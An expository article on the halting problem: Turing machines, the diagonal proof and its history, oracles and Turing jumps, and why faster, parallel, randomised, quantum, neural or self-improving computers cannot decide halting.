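# The halting problem and the computational limits that no faster computer removes

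## Programs, Turing machines and what it means to solve a problem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every computer program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. A proof that grew out of the English mathematician Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no single program can do this without error. The proof is mathematical, so it holds regardless of a computer's speed or design. The result has since entered debates about superintelligence, a hypothetical system that, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers argue from the halting problem that such a system would face a limit on its abilities, or that nobody could ever certify one as safe. Judging those arguments requires some definitions, because they depend on exactly what the theorem rules out.

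### Three programs

A program that consists of the single instruction "print 0" stops. A program that consists of "while true, do nothing" never does, because the condition always holds and the computer goes round the loop for ever. Anyone who can read the two programs can see both answers. A third program is hardly longer:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
print n
```

The test in the second line always finishes, since only finitely many pairs of primes are small enough to add up to n. The program begins with 4 = 2 + 2, goes on to 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7, and stops only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception, so nobody knows whether this four-line program stops. A long enough run will find an exception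 if there is one, but if the conjecture is true, the program will run for ever, and an observer could never conclude this from the run alone.

### The Turing machine

A theorem about all programs requires an exact definition of a program. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his definition on a simplified version of a person calculating with pencil and squared paper. The paper becomes a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next.

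Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. It needs only two rules. In state A, it prints 0, moves right and goes to state B. In state B, it prints 1, moves right and goes back to state A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with four working states that adds two numbers and then stops. A row of n + 1 ones represents the number n, a single 0 separates the two numbers, and a blank square counts as 0.

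| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | no rule needed | write 0, move right, go to q2 |
| q2 | write 1, move right, go to q3 | write 1, move right, stay in q2 |
| q3 | write 0, move right, go to q4 | write 1, move left, stay in q3 |
| q4 | no rule needed | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts on the leftmost square of 1 1 0 1 1. Bold type marks the scanned square.

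| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q1 | **1** 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | q2 | 0 **1** 0 1 1 |
| 2 | q2 | 0 1 **0** 1 1 |
| 3 | q3 | 0 1 1 **1** 1 |
| 4 | q3 | 0 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 5 | q3 | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 6 | q3 | **0** 1 1 1 1 |
| 7 | q4 | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 8 | halt | 0 0 **1** 1 1 |

Three ones remain, which stand for 2. The machine erases a one, fills the gap between the two rows, then moves back and erases another one. None of this requires understanding addition, so a clerk who couldn't add could still get the right answer by following the table.

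No real computer has an unlimited tape, but the definition of a Turing machine deliberately allows one and sets no limit on the number of steps. This ensures that nothing counts as uncomputable merely because time or memory ran out, so a proof that no Turing machine can do a job also applies to the machines people can build.

### One machine that runs all the others

A rule table is a finite piece of text, and Turing showed how to turn any such text into a whole number. He wrote each rule as a string of letters, separated the rules with semicolons, and replaced each character with a digit. His version of the 0, 1, 0, 1 machine becomes a 47-digit number that begins 3133253. Every Turing machine gets at least one number, and each such number completely determines its machine.

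He then described a universal machine, a single Turing machine that can run any other whose description is written on its tape. It keeps a record of what is on the other machine's tape, which square that machine is scanning and what state it is in. In each cycle, the universal machine searches the description for the rule that fits the latest record, applies it and writes down the result. Its own table of rules never changes. A different task requires only different text on the tape, which is how an ordinary computer runs a spreadsheet and a chess program on the same chip.

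The halting problem depends on programs being able to take other programs as input. We can therefore ask for a program that examines the text of another program and reports whether that program stops. Compilers and virus scanners also take programs as input, but for different purposes.

### What counts as solving a problem

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that one method must answer. Determining whether any given whole number is prime is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one of its questions. The halting problem is also a decision problem, with one question for each pair of a program and an input: does the program halt on that input? A solution would be a single program that answers this question for every pair.

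A decision problem is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer, whichever member of the family it receives. Primality is decidable, since trial division settles every case. A problem is undecidable if no program does this. The word therefore applies to families and never to a single question. Consider the Goldbach program again. One of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the correct answer to whether it stops. Nobody knows which of the two is right, but a program with the right answer exists. (Logicians also call a statement undecidable when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, which is a different matter.)

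A problem is semi-decidable, which is a weaker condition than being decidable, if a program can confirm every "yes" case in finite time but may run for ever on "no" cases. The halting problem is semi-decidable because the universal machine can run any given program and report "yes" if it stops. If the program never stops, the universal machine runs for ever without reporting an answer.

If a machine returns to the same state, scanned square and tape contents as at some earlier moment, it must repeat itself from then on, because its rules allow only one next step from each situation. A checker that records past situations will catch every loop of this sort, including "while true, do nothing". Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the only difficult cases are therefore programs that run for ever without repeating. The Goldbach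 program would be one of these if the conjecture is true, since n grows each time round the loop.

If a problem is semi-decidable on both sides, meaning that one program confirms every "yes" and another confirms every "no", then it is decidable, because running the two programs in alternating steps eventually produces an answer. A program can confirm every "yes" for the halting problem, so the proof that the problem is undecidable implies that no program can confirm every "no".

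### From Hilbert's question to Turing's answer

Turing set out to answer a question that the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had made prominent in a 1928 textbook. The question concerned first-order logic, a formal language built from "and", "not", "for all", "there exists" and symbols for properties and relations. Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any given formula of this language is provable. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and it is still known by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem.

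The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis* reports that in 1921 Hilbert's colleague Heinrich Behmann compared a decision method for the whole language to the philosophers' stone, because it would let mathematicians hand the proving of theorems to hired labourers. Logicians had reason for optimism because they already had decision methods for two fragments of the language, one without "for all" and "there exists", the other with properties but no relations. Hilbert and Ackermann wrote that they expected a computational treatment of the whole language to be possible, but they cut that sentence from the 1938 edition.

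To give a positive answer, someone only had to find a method and show that it worked. A negative answer was harder because it had to cover every possible method, and "method" had no exact definition. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently supplied definitions. Church defined calculability through the lambda calculus, a system of repeated substitution in formulas, and published his negative answer a few months before Turing. Turing based his definition on his machines, in a paper that reached the London Mathematical Society on 28 May 1936.

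The word "halt" does not occur in that paper. Turing was interested in numbers such as π, whose digits never end, so he counted a machine as successful if it kept printing digits for ever. He called such a machine circle-free, and he called a machine circular if it printed only finitely many digits. These terms can be slightly misleading. Hamkins and Nenu imagine a program that prints another digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. If only finitely many pairs exist, the program is circular in Turing's sense, even though it keeps searching ever larger numbers without going round in a circle.

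Turing proved that no machine can decide which machines are circle-free. He used this to prove that no machine can decide whether a given machine ever prints the symbol 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A method for deciding whether any given formula is provable, which the *Entscheidungsproblem* asks for, would therefore also decide whether a machine ever prints a 0, so no such method exists.

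The halting version of the problem came later. Petzold (2007), in *Turing and the Halting Problem*, reports that the logician Stephen Kleene recast the machines in lectures from 1941, so that a machine that stopped had succeeded and one that ran on had failed. Kleene wrote in his 1952 textbook that no algorithm decides whether any given machine eventually stops. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, traced the name. The logician Martin Davis thought he had probably first used it in lectures in 1952. It apparently first appeared in print in 1957, in a text by Hartley Rogers, who had seen the manuscript of Davis's 1958 book.

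Rogers credited the result to Turing, and most textbooks have followed him. Lucas thinks this is a mistake. Hamkins and Nenu agree with Lucas on the mathematics but accept a qualified credit to Turing, because the printing and halting questions are easy to convert into each other. For example, if a program is altered to print a special mark just before it stops, and at no other time, then asking whether it stops is the same as asking whether it prints the mark.

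### The Church–Turing thesis

Church's and Turing's proofs apply to methods that fit their exact definitions. The conclusion that no method solves the *Entscheidungsproblem* also depends on the claim that these definitions leave no method out. This claim is the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following a fixed procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a fixed procedure in this sense has finitely many exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

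Turing argued mainly from the limits of a person calculating on paper. Such a person can tell only finitely many symbols apart at a glance, can take in only a limited stretch of paper at once, and passes through only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing knew that "state of mind" might sound vague, so he offered a written note as a substitute. He imagined a worker who does one step at a sitting, leaves a note on how to continue, and then forgets everything. The note and the symbols on the paper must together determine the next step, and a machine can follow the note as well as a person can.

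Separate support comes from the fact that different definitions picked out the same functions. Kleene, in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, counts three: lambda-definability, which he and others investigated in 1931–33, the "general recursiveness" of Jacques Herbrand and Kurt Gödel in 1934, and Turing's computability in 1936. Their agreement is good evidence that this class of functions is natural. By itself it is weaker evidence that the class includes every function that can be calculated, since all three definitions could in principle share an omission. Gödel seems to have had this concern. He found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", by Church's account, and accepted it only after he saw Turing's analysis, which starts from the activity of calculating rather than from a formalism.

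The thesis is still not a theorem, because it equates an informal notion with an exact one, and a proof needs exact notions on both sides. Turing said that any argument for it must ultimately rest on "appeals to intuition". The logician Emil Post called Church's version a working hypothesis and objected to presenting it as a definition, because a definition would hide the need to keep testing it. The theorem that no Turing machine decides halting does not depend on the thesis, which is needed only for the broader claim that no fixed procedure decides halting. The thesis concerns what people can calculate by rote. Whether some physical device could do more is a separate question, and if one could, that would not contradict anything Church or Turing claimed.

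### Unsolvable, slow and unanswered

People often confuse three very different situations. In the first, no program can solve the problem, and better ideas or equipment would not change that. The halting problem is the standard example, even though it is easy to tell whether many individual programs halt.

In the second, a program exists but needs so many steps that large cases are out of practical reach. Such a problem is decidable but intractable. The truth-table test, for example, checks whether a formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. It always finishes with the right answer, but each added variable doubles the number of rows in the table. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, and 300 need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Part of this slowness comes from the method, since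 cleverer tests settle many large formulas quickly. For some other decidable problems, mathematicians have proved that every correct method must be slow on some large cases. Even these problems have a correct method, which undecidable problems lack.

Goldbach's conjecture is an example of the third situation, a question nobody has answered yet. "Open" describes what mathematicians currently know, which a new proof can change. A proof of the conjecture would show that the four-line program above runs for ever. That would settle one case of the halting problem, but the general problem would still be undecidable.

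## The proof that no program can decide halting

The proof begins by supposing that somebody has written the program that the halting problem calls for. Call it `halts`. It takes the text of a program P and an input x, and it always stops. It returns true if P eventually stops on x, and false if P runs for ever. With `halts` available, a programmer can write another program in four lines:

```
1  program q(p):
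2      if halts(p, p) is true:
3          loop for ever
4      otherwise: stop
```

The input to q is the text of some program p. Line 2 calls `halts` to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. Giving a program its own text is unusual but legitimate. A word-counting program, for example, can count the words in its own source code. Lines 3 and 4 then make q do the opposite of what `halts` predicted for p.

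Since q is a program, its own text can be its input. When q runs on that text, line 2 becomes `halts(q, q)`, which returns either true or false.

- If it returns true, the prediction is that q stops on its own text. Line 3 then sends q into an endless loop, so the prediction is wrong.
- If it returns false, the prediction is that q runs for ever on its own text. Line 4 then stops q at once, so the prediction is wrong.

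Either way `halts` gives a wrong answer, although we supposed that it never does. So no such program exists.

The argument also shows how to construct, for any proposed halting checker, a specific program on which the checker fails. That program is q with the checker inserted into line 2. Four crude checkers show how this happens.

| Checker | Result for its own q | What that q does on its own text |
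|---|---|---|
| Always returns true | true | runs for ever |
| Always returns false | false | stops |
| Runs P on x for a million steps, then returns true if P has stopped and false if not | false | stops after more than a million steps |
| Runs P on x until it stops, then returns true | none | runs for ever |

The q built from the checker with the million-step cut-off can't stop within a million steps, because line 2 runs the checker, which works through a million steps of q before giving up. The checker then returns false, and q moves on to line 4 and stops. A checker with a long enough cut-off would get this q right but fail on the q built from itself. The last checker in the table is the universal machine in its simplest form. It never gives a wrong answer, but it never finishes checking its own q.

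### The same proof as a table

Every program is a finite text, so we can list all programs by length and then alphabetically, as p1, p2, p3 and so on. We can then draw a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text as input, writing S where the program stops on that input and R where it runs for ever. The entries here are invented, and bold type marks the diagonal, where each program takes its own text as input.

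| Program | Input p1 | Input p2 | Input p3 | Input p4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | **S** | R | S | S | … |
| p2 | R | **R** | S | R | … |
| p3 | S | S | **S** | R | … |
| p4 | R | S | R | **R** | … |
| Diagonal, flipped | R | S | R | S | … |

The bottom row differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on, so it matches no row in the table. Since the table has a row for every program, no program behaves as the bottom row describes. If `halts` existed, q would behave that way, so `halts` cannot exist. Georg Cantor used the same flipped diagonal in the nineteenth century to prove that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

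The table also shows why no program can confirm every "runs for ever" case. If one could, another program could call it on p and p's own text and stop once it got confirmation. That second program would have the bottom row's behaviour.

### How Turing's argument differed

Turing's 1936 paper used a diagonal of digits instead of the four-line program. The proof starts with a list of all the circle-free machines, the ones that print digits without end. It takes the first digit of the first machine, the second digit of the second and so on, and changes each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0. No machine on the list prints the resulting sequence, which Turing called β. If a machine could pick out the circle-free machines from all the others, a machine could also compute β. That machine would be circle-free and therefore on the list, which is a contradiction, so no machine can pick them out. Turing pointed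 out that this does not prove that the circle-free machines cannot be listed, because that conclusion assumes a machine can compute β.

Turing considered that proof perfectly sound but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". So he gave another proof that doesn't reverse any digits. Suppose a machine D can tell whether any given machine is circle-free. Then a machine H could go through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using D to test whether each one describes a circle-free machine. H copies the first digit printed by the first circle-free machine it finds, the second digit printed by the second, and so on.

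Eventually H reaches the number that describes H. D can't correctly classify H as circular, because each stage of H's work ends, so H prints digits forever. Suppose instead that H is the tenth machine D classifies as circle-free. H must then copy the tenth digit of its own output. To find that digit, H has to simulate itself up to this same point, where the simulated H must also find the tenth digit, and so on without end. H never prints the digit, so it is circular after all. Neither verdict can be correct, so D can't exist.

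Hamkins and Nenu point out that the circle-free problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so proving it undecidable establishes less than proving the halting problem undecidable. Turing came closer in his next step, where he proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine ever prints a 0. Suppose a machine E could decide this. For any machine M, let M1 be a copy that prints some other mark in place of its first 0, let M2 do the same for its first two 0s, and so on. A new machine uses E to test M, M1, M2 and the rest in turn, and prints a 0 only if it finds one that never prints a 0. The new machine therefore prints a 0 exactly when M prints finitely many 0s, so running E on it would show whether M prints infinitely many. The same method works for 1s, and the two results together would decide whether M is circle-free, which no machine can do.

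Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing didn't need this detour. From E, we can build a program that reads any program's text and prints a 0 exactly when E predicts that the program, run on its own text, will never print a 0. When the new program is run on its own text, it prints a 0 exactly when E predicts that it never will, so E is wrong about it, just as `halts` is wrong about q.

They also relay Peter Millican's argument about where Turing got the idea. A footnote in Turing's paper cites two pages of a textbook that discuss paradoxes of definition, including Jules Richard's. Richard's paradox starts with a list of every number that an English phrase defines. Changing each digit along the list's diagonal produces a number missing from the list, yet the phrase that describes this procedure seems to define it. Millican thinks Turing replaced "definable in English" with "computable" and saw that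 the paradox could be avoided only if no machine can pick out the circle-free machines.

In 1965, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a short program much like q in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. According to Paulson's *On Turing machines* (2022), Strachey claimed that Turing had told him of a proof for the halting problem itself. Strachey concluded that a function giving the right answer for every program "cannot exist". The blogger egdaylight recounts a reply from H. G. ApSimon, who thought this went too far. Every program either stops or doesn't, so a function that assigns the right answer to each program exists, whether or not anyone knows its values. ApSimon was right, since the proof shows only that no program computes the function.

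### What the proof uses and what it leaves out

The proof requires a programming language in which a program can take another program's text as input (line 1), call another program (line 2), and reverse an answer, by looping when the answer is "stops" and stopping when it is "runs for ever". Turing machines and all general-purpose programming languages can do this. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the argument carries over to essentially any notion of computation, so programs of any one kind cannot decide halting for programs of that same kind.

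The argument can fail for a language that lacks one of these abilities. For example, if a language can repeat steps only with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance, no program in it can contain line 3. Its halting problem is easy because every program stops, but the language cannot compute some functions that ordinary programs can.

The proof holds however much time and memory `halts` uses. Even if it took a trillion years over each answer, it would still be wrong about q. The proof also holds whatever method `halts` uses, including one that nobody has thought of yet, because line 2 would call it in the same way.

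### One case and the whole family

For every checker, there is a program q on which it fails, but no single program makes every checker fail. Once we know whether a particular q halts, we can add a line to the checker that returns the right answer for it. The repaired checker is a different program, though, and it fails on a different q. Automating the repairs doesn't help, because a program that repairs itself is still a checker with its own q.

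No single pair of a program and an input is undecidable, because either "print yes" or "print no" gives the right answer, as with the Goldbach program. Any finite collection of pairs is also decidable. Ten pairs, for example, have 1,024 possible lists of answers, and a program that stores the correct list exists. Only an infinite family of pairs can be undecidable, because a finite program cannot store infinitely many separate answers and must compute them by some method.

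An infinite family needn't include every program, though. Hamkins and Nenu note that the problem is still undecidable for a single fixed program with varying input if that program is a universal machine, since its inputs can describe every other program. The problem is also undecidable if we fix the input and let only the program vary, since any program with an input x can be rewritten as one that starts from a blank tape and first writes x on it.

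A correct answer sheet can exist without anyone being able to find it. In 1936, Turing considered this for the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the number n describes a circle-free machine and 0 if it doesn't. He wrote that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, they would need an essentially new method to get any more. The theorem allows for an endless series of new methods, but no program can contain or generate all of them.

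### Is the self-referring program a trick?

If `halts` is a program, then q is one too, because q contains only a call to `halts`, a test, a loop and an instruction to stop. This answers the suspicion some people have that the contradiction comes from q and not from `halts`. ApSimon suspected something similar in 1965, when he argued that the most Strachey could conclude was that either the function doesn't exist or the self-referring routine isn't a program. Anyone who denies that q is a program must also deny that `halts` is, which is what the theorem states.

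Any checker that always returns an answer is wrong about infinitely many pairs of program and input, so its errors extend beyond q, which nobody would write except to make a checker fail. If it were wrong about only finitely many pairs, a programmer could correct them all with a finite table of exceptions and have a perfect `halts`, which is impossible. A perfect checker would also have to handle programs that nobody designed as traps. For example, a single call to it would settle Goldbach's conjecture by determining whether the four-line search for a counterexample ever stops. However, the proof doesn't show how often a checker would fail on the programs people actually write.

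### Can the checker reply "don't know"?

A halting checker is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict and complete if it always gives a verdict. The proof shows that no halting checker is both. A checker that may reply "don't know" can be sound, trivially so if it gives that reply for every program.

For a sound checker, we change line 2 so that q loops if the checker returns "stops" and stops if it returns anything else, and then run q on its own text. The checker can't return "stops", because q would then loop and the verdict would be wrong. It can't return "runs for ever" either, because q would then stop. If the checker always replies, it must return "don't know". This makes q stop, so the checker has failed to give a verdict on a program that stops.

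A sound checker must also abstain on infinitely many pairs, since a finite table of answers could fill finitely many gaps. The termination checkers that engineers use on real programs often abstain, which is reasonable if they still settle most of the cases that matter. Two sound checkers can cover some of each other's gaps, but a program that runs both is itself a sound checker, so it has gaps too.

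### Halting oracles and the ladder of harder problems

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing imagined a device, which he called an oracle, that answers every instance of some undecidable problem in one step. He did not explain how it might work, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". An oracle machine, which can consult this device, has an ordinary table of rules plus one special state. When it enters that state, the oracle reads a question from the tape, and the machine moves to one of two other states, depending on the answer.

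Turing's oracle answered questions in number theory, but a simpler example is an oracle that answers every halting question about ordinary programs. Such an oracle leads to no contradiction. We can write a version of q that consults the oracle about its own text and does the opposite, but this q is not an ordinary program because it uses the oracle, and the oracle only has to be right about ordinary programs.

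Programs that use the oracle have a halting problem too. If one of them, `halts1`, could decide it for all of them, we could put `halts1` into line 2. The new q would then use the oracle whenever `halts1` does, so `halts1` would have to be right about q as well. But when q runs on its own text, it does the opposite of `halts1`'s answer. This is the same contradiction as before, so `halts1` can't exist. Turing said that the argument "may be taken over directly" from his 1936 paper.

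A halting oracle can't decide whether a machine M is circle-free, meaning that M prints digits for ever. For any number n, we can find out whether M prints at least n digits by asking the oracle about a program that runs M and stops at the nth digit. But M is circle-free only if the answer is yes for every n. We could write a program that uses the oracle to check n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops if it finds a number of digits that M never reaches. This program runs for ever exactly when M is circle-free, but the oracle only answers halting questions about programs that don't use it.

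A stronger oracle could answer them, but programs that used it would have an even harder halting problem. Logicians call each such step a Turing jump. Wikipedia's *Turing jump* defines the jump of any problem X as a harder problem X′, the halting problem for machines with an oracle for X. None of those machines can decide X′. In the usual notation, 0 stands for the decidable problems and each prime mark for one jump.

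| Oracle available | A problem that remains undecidable | Level of that problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does this ordinary program stop? | 0′ |
| Halting oracle for ordinary programs | Does this ordinary program print digits for ever? | 0″ |
| Oracle for 0″ | Does this program, which may use the 0″ oracle, stop? | 0‴ |

Hamkins and Nenu place the circle-free problem exactly at 0″, one jump above the halting problem. There is no highest level. The same proof applies even to an oracle that could answer every question at levels 0′, 0″, 0‴ and so on, because the programs that consulted it would have a halting problem that none of them could decide.

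## Why speed, memory, quantum hardware and self-improvement do not remove the limit

The simplest way to find out whether a program stops is to run it and wait. As with the Goldbach program, waiting can confirm that a program stops but never that it runs for ever. A faster computer can confirm sooner that a program stops, and can do so for more programs in the same time, but however long a program has run, it could still stop later.

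In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay work through a toy machine with eight programs, each three bits long. Two programs stop at step 1, a third has stopped by step 8, and three more stop by steps 14, 15 and 16. The other two, 001 and 101, never stop. An observer at step 8 sees five programs still running and cannot tell that three of them will finish. If the observer knew that any program that stops on this machine does so within 16 steps, they could conclude that the two still running after step 16 will never stop.

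A safe waiting time like this exists for programs of any given length. Only finitely many programs have that length, so there is a longest running time among those that stop, and any program still running after that many steps will never stop. This waiting time is useful only if a program can calculate it.

### No computable rule gives a safe waiting time

Suppose somebody has written a program `wait` that takes a program P and an input x and returns a safe waiting time, so that if P has not stopped on x after that many steps, it never will. The rule may depend on anything in P's text, such as its length or the way its loops are nested. Then a halting checker takes only three more lines:

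```
program halts(P, x):
    t = wait(P, x)
    run P on x for t steps
    return true if P has stopped, false if not
```

This checker would always finish and always be right, which is impossible, so `wait` cannot exist. Any proposed rule fails on the q built from it, just as the million-step cut-off did.

Rules that depend only on a program's size fail much more widely. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting when started on a blank tape. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, point out that a program that computes S(n) would decide halting, because we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps and conclude that it never halts if it is still running. *Physical unknowables* makes the same argument for programs n bits long. The argument also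 rules out a computable overestimate of S(n), since running a machine for extra steps would not change the answer.

S(n) eventually overtakes every computable function f and stays ahead of it, as *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) states. To see why, let g(n) be the largest of f(1), f(2), ..., f(2n). We can build a machine that uses n states to write n ones on the tape, then a fixed number c of further states to calculate g(n) and write that many ones. This machine has n + c states and halts after more than g(n) steps, so S(n + c) is greater than g(n). When n is at least c, n + c is at most 2n, so g(n) is at least f(n + c). Therefore S(n + c) is greater than f(n + c) for every n from c onward. If we use a rule such as "wait 10 to the power 10ⁿ steps", then for every n beyond a certain point, some n-state machine will run longer than that before it halts.

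Assuming a computable probability distribution over running times, Calude and Stay calculate a time T after which the probability that a program will still stop is below any chosen level, such as one in a million. The result depends largely on this assumption, because any such distribution gives very long times very little probability. The probability cannot simply be the fraction of programs that stop after T. If a computable T guaranteed that this fraction was less than one in 2ⁿ⁺¹ for n-bit programs, then none would stop after T, since a single program is already one in 2ⁿ. Computing T would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Calude and Stay support their assumption with a theorem that the times at which an n-bit program can stop become extremely sparse after about 2ⁿ steps. A program can still stop at one of these times, so the theorem gives a reason to doubt that a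 program still running will halt, but it cannot prove that the program won't.

### Faster machines, more machines and coin tosses

Most proposals for getting around the limit fail for the same reason. If an ordinary program can reproduce a device's answers, however slowly, then the device cannot decide halting, because the program would decide it too. Even a slow program cannot do this, since the proof that `halts` cannot exist does not depend on how long `halts` takes.

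A computer that is a million times faster does in one second what the older one did in eleven and a half days, but it takes the same steps and gets the same results. Steady growth in speed doesn't help either. A computer that doubled its speed every year for a century would end up about 10³⁰ times faster, having still completed only finitely many steps. (A machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time would be another matter, which depends on physics.)

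A thousand processors can run a thousand programs at once, but one processor can do the same job at a thousandth of the speed by running a step of each program in turn. The same is true even if the number of processors keeps growing. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) discusses a machine that splits into parallel copies whenever it has a choice of moves. With two choices at each step, there are 2ᵗ copies after t steps. An ordinary machine can trace all the branches to a depth of one step, then two, then three, and so on. It can therefore compute whatever the branching machine does, although it may take exponentially longer.

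A program that tosses coins cannot decide halting, even if it only has to give the right verdict with a probability of at least two-thirds on every question. If such a program existed, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses, starting with the shortest, and add up the probability of the runs that end in each verdict. Once one verdict had more than half of the total probability, it would have to be the right one, so the ordinary program could decide halting without tossing any coins, which is impossible. Coin tosses can still match the right answers by luck, but the chance of matching 50 in a row is less than one in 10¹⁵.

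### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, and the squared size of an amplitude gives the probability of reading out that string. Each operation multiplies the list by a matrix. An ordinary program can simulate this if it can calculate the entries of the matrices, as it can for the operations that quantum algorithms use. It stores the list, does the multiplications to as many decimal places as the answer requires, and works out the probabilities. The argument about coin tosses therefore applies, so no quantum program decides halting.

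The memory needed to simulate a quantum computer on a classical one doubles with each added qubit. According to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), storing the state of N qubits takes 2ᴺ⁺³ bytes, or eight bytes per amplitude, so 33 qubits fill 64 gibibytes. A simulation of 48 qubits took 16,384 of the processors in JUPITER, a German supercomputer. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes a 50-qubit simulation on the same computer. Storing the roughly 10¹⁵ amplitudes at double precision would have needed eight times the usable memory, so the simulation stored them more compactly.

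Nobody will ever store the amplitudes of 300 qubits this way, because there are as many of them as there are rows in a truth table with 300 variables. That matters for chemistry or code-breaking, where a quantum computer may be useful mainly for its speed, but it does not change which problems are decidable. Simulating a quantum computer can also take less memory than storing the full list of amplitudes. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) cites a proof that an ordinary computer needs only a polynomial amount of memory to reproduce the answers of quantum computations that finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is limited by some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The ordinary computer may still need exponentially many steps.

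### Trained networks and programs that rewrite themselves

A trained neural network consists of a finite list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed arithmetic procedure that turns an input into an output. An ordinary program can store the weights and carry out the procedure, as happens whenever a network runs on a chip. The proof covers all programs, including those that use weights no programmer chose by hand. A network trained on millions of labelled examples might be right about most of the programs people show it. But if it always gives a verdict, we can put it into line 2 of q, and it will be wrong about that q.

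Self-improvement can replace a checker that fails today with a different one tomorrow, but the whole series of versions is still one program that stores its current instructions where it can edit them. Suppose that a program P₀ examines its own text and writes a better version P₁, which writes P₂, and so on. A universal machine can run the whole series by starting with the text of P₀, following its instructions, and switching to the new text whenever they replace the old one. The rules of the universal machine never change, and P₀ determines everything that follows. The thousandth version may be a million times longer than P₀, but anyone with P₀ and the number 1,000 can reconstruct it.

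If this series eventually answers every halting question, perhaps after many rounds of improvement, then the combined program is a candidate for `halts`, and it fails on its own q. That q contains the whole process of improvement, so replacing P₀ with P₁ doesn't fix the failure.

A simple program can achieve a weaker goal, which is to settle eventually on the right verdict about whether any given program P stops. It prints "runs for ever", starts running P, and prints "stops" if P stops. It changes its verdict at most once, and its final verdict is always right. A self-improving system could also revise its verdicts until each one is correct. But nobody could tell in general when a verdict had become final, because a rule for telling would give a time after which any program still running would never stop, and that would solve the halting problem.

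### What changes with data from outside

The argument about P₀ assumes that the system generates each new version by computation. If it also reads sensors, consults people or downloads files, P₀ no longer determines what it becomes. At any moment, the system has received only finitely many bits, and we could add them to its text to get an ordinary program with the same abilities. New data can settle more cases, but a system that works from fixed data still has the same limit.

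An endless supply of data could in principle do more, and little would be enough. For each length n, an outside source would supply the number of n-bit programs that stop. The system would run all 2ⁿ programs in parallel until that many had stopped, and the rest must run for ever. The number takes at most n + 1 bits to write down, but it is enough to decide whether each of the 2ⁿ programs stops. In Calude and Stay's example, six of the eight 3-bit programs stop. Anyone who knows this can run all eight until the sixth stops at step 16, and then conclude that 001 and 101 never will.

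No program can calculate these numbers for every n, because it could then be used to decide halting. If a program could generate the outside data, we could combine it with the system into a single program, which would still be subject to the limit. So the data can remove the limit only if it is uncomputable. The data must also be correct, which the system can't fully check. If the supplied number is too small, the system declares that some halting programs never halt, and if it is too large, the system waits forever.

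Broersma and his co-authors use this point against a claim about neural networks. In 2011, Jérémie Cabessa and Hava Siegelmann proved that networks whose weights "evolve" can compute more than a Turing machine, and suggested that evolution might play a crucial part in what networks can compute. Broersma and his co-authors observe that the model supplies the weight changes as a sequence of ever more precise numbers. The network doesn't compute these changes, and they don't come from interaction with an environment. The extra power comes from the supplied sequence, and exists only if that sequence is uncomputable.

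### The objection that real computers have finite memory

Turing machines have unlimited tape, whereas every computer anyone has built has a fixed amount of memory. A device with n bits of memory, including its record of which instruction comes next, can be in at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it runs for 2ⁿ steps without stopping, it must have been in some configuration twice. If it also receives no input along the way, it will repeat the same cycle for ever. Halting is therefore decidable for such devices, because one that has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps never will.

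The objection is correct, but the waiting times are enormous. The table assumes 10¹⁸ steps a second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers do arithmetic.

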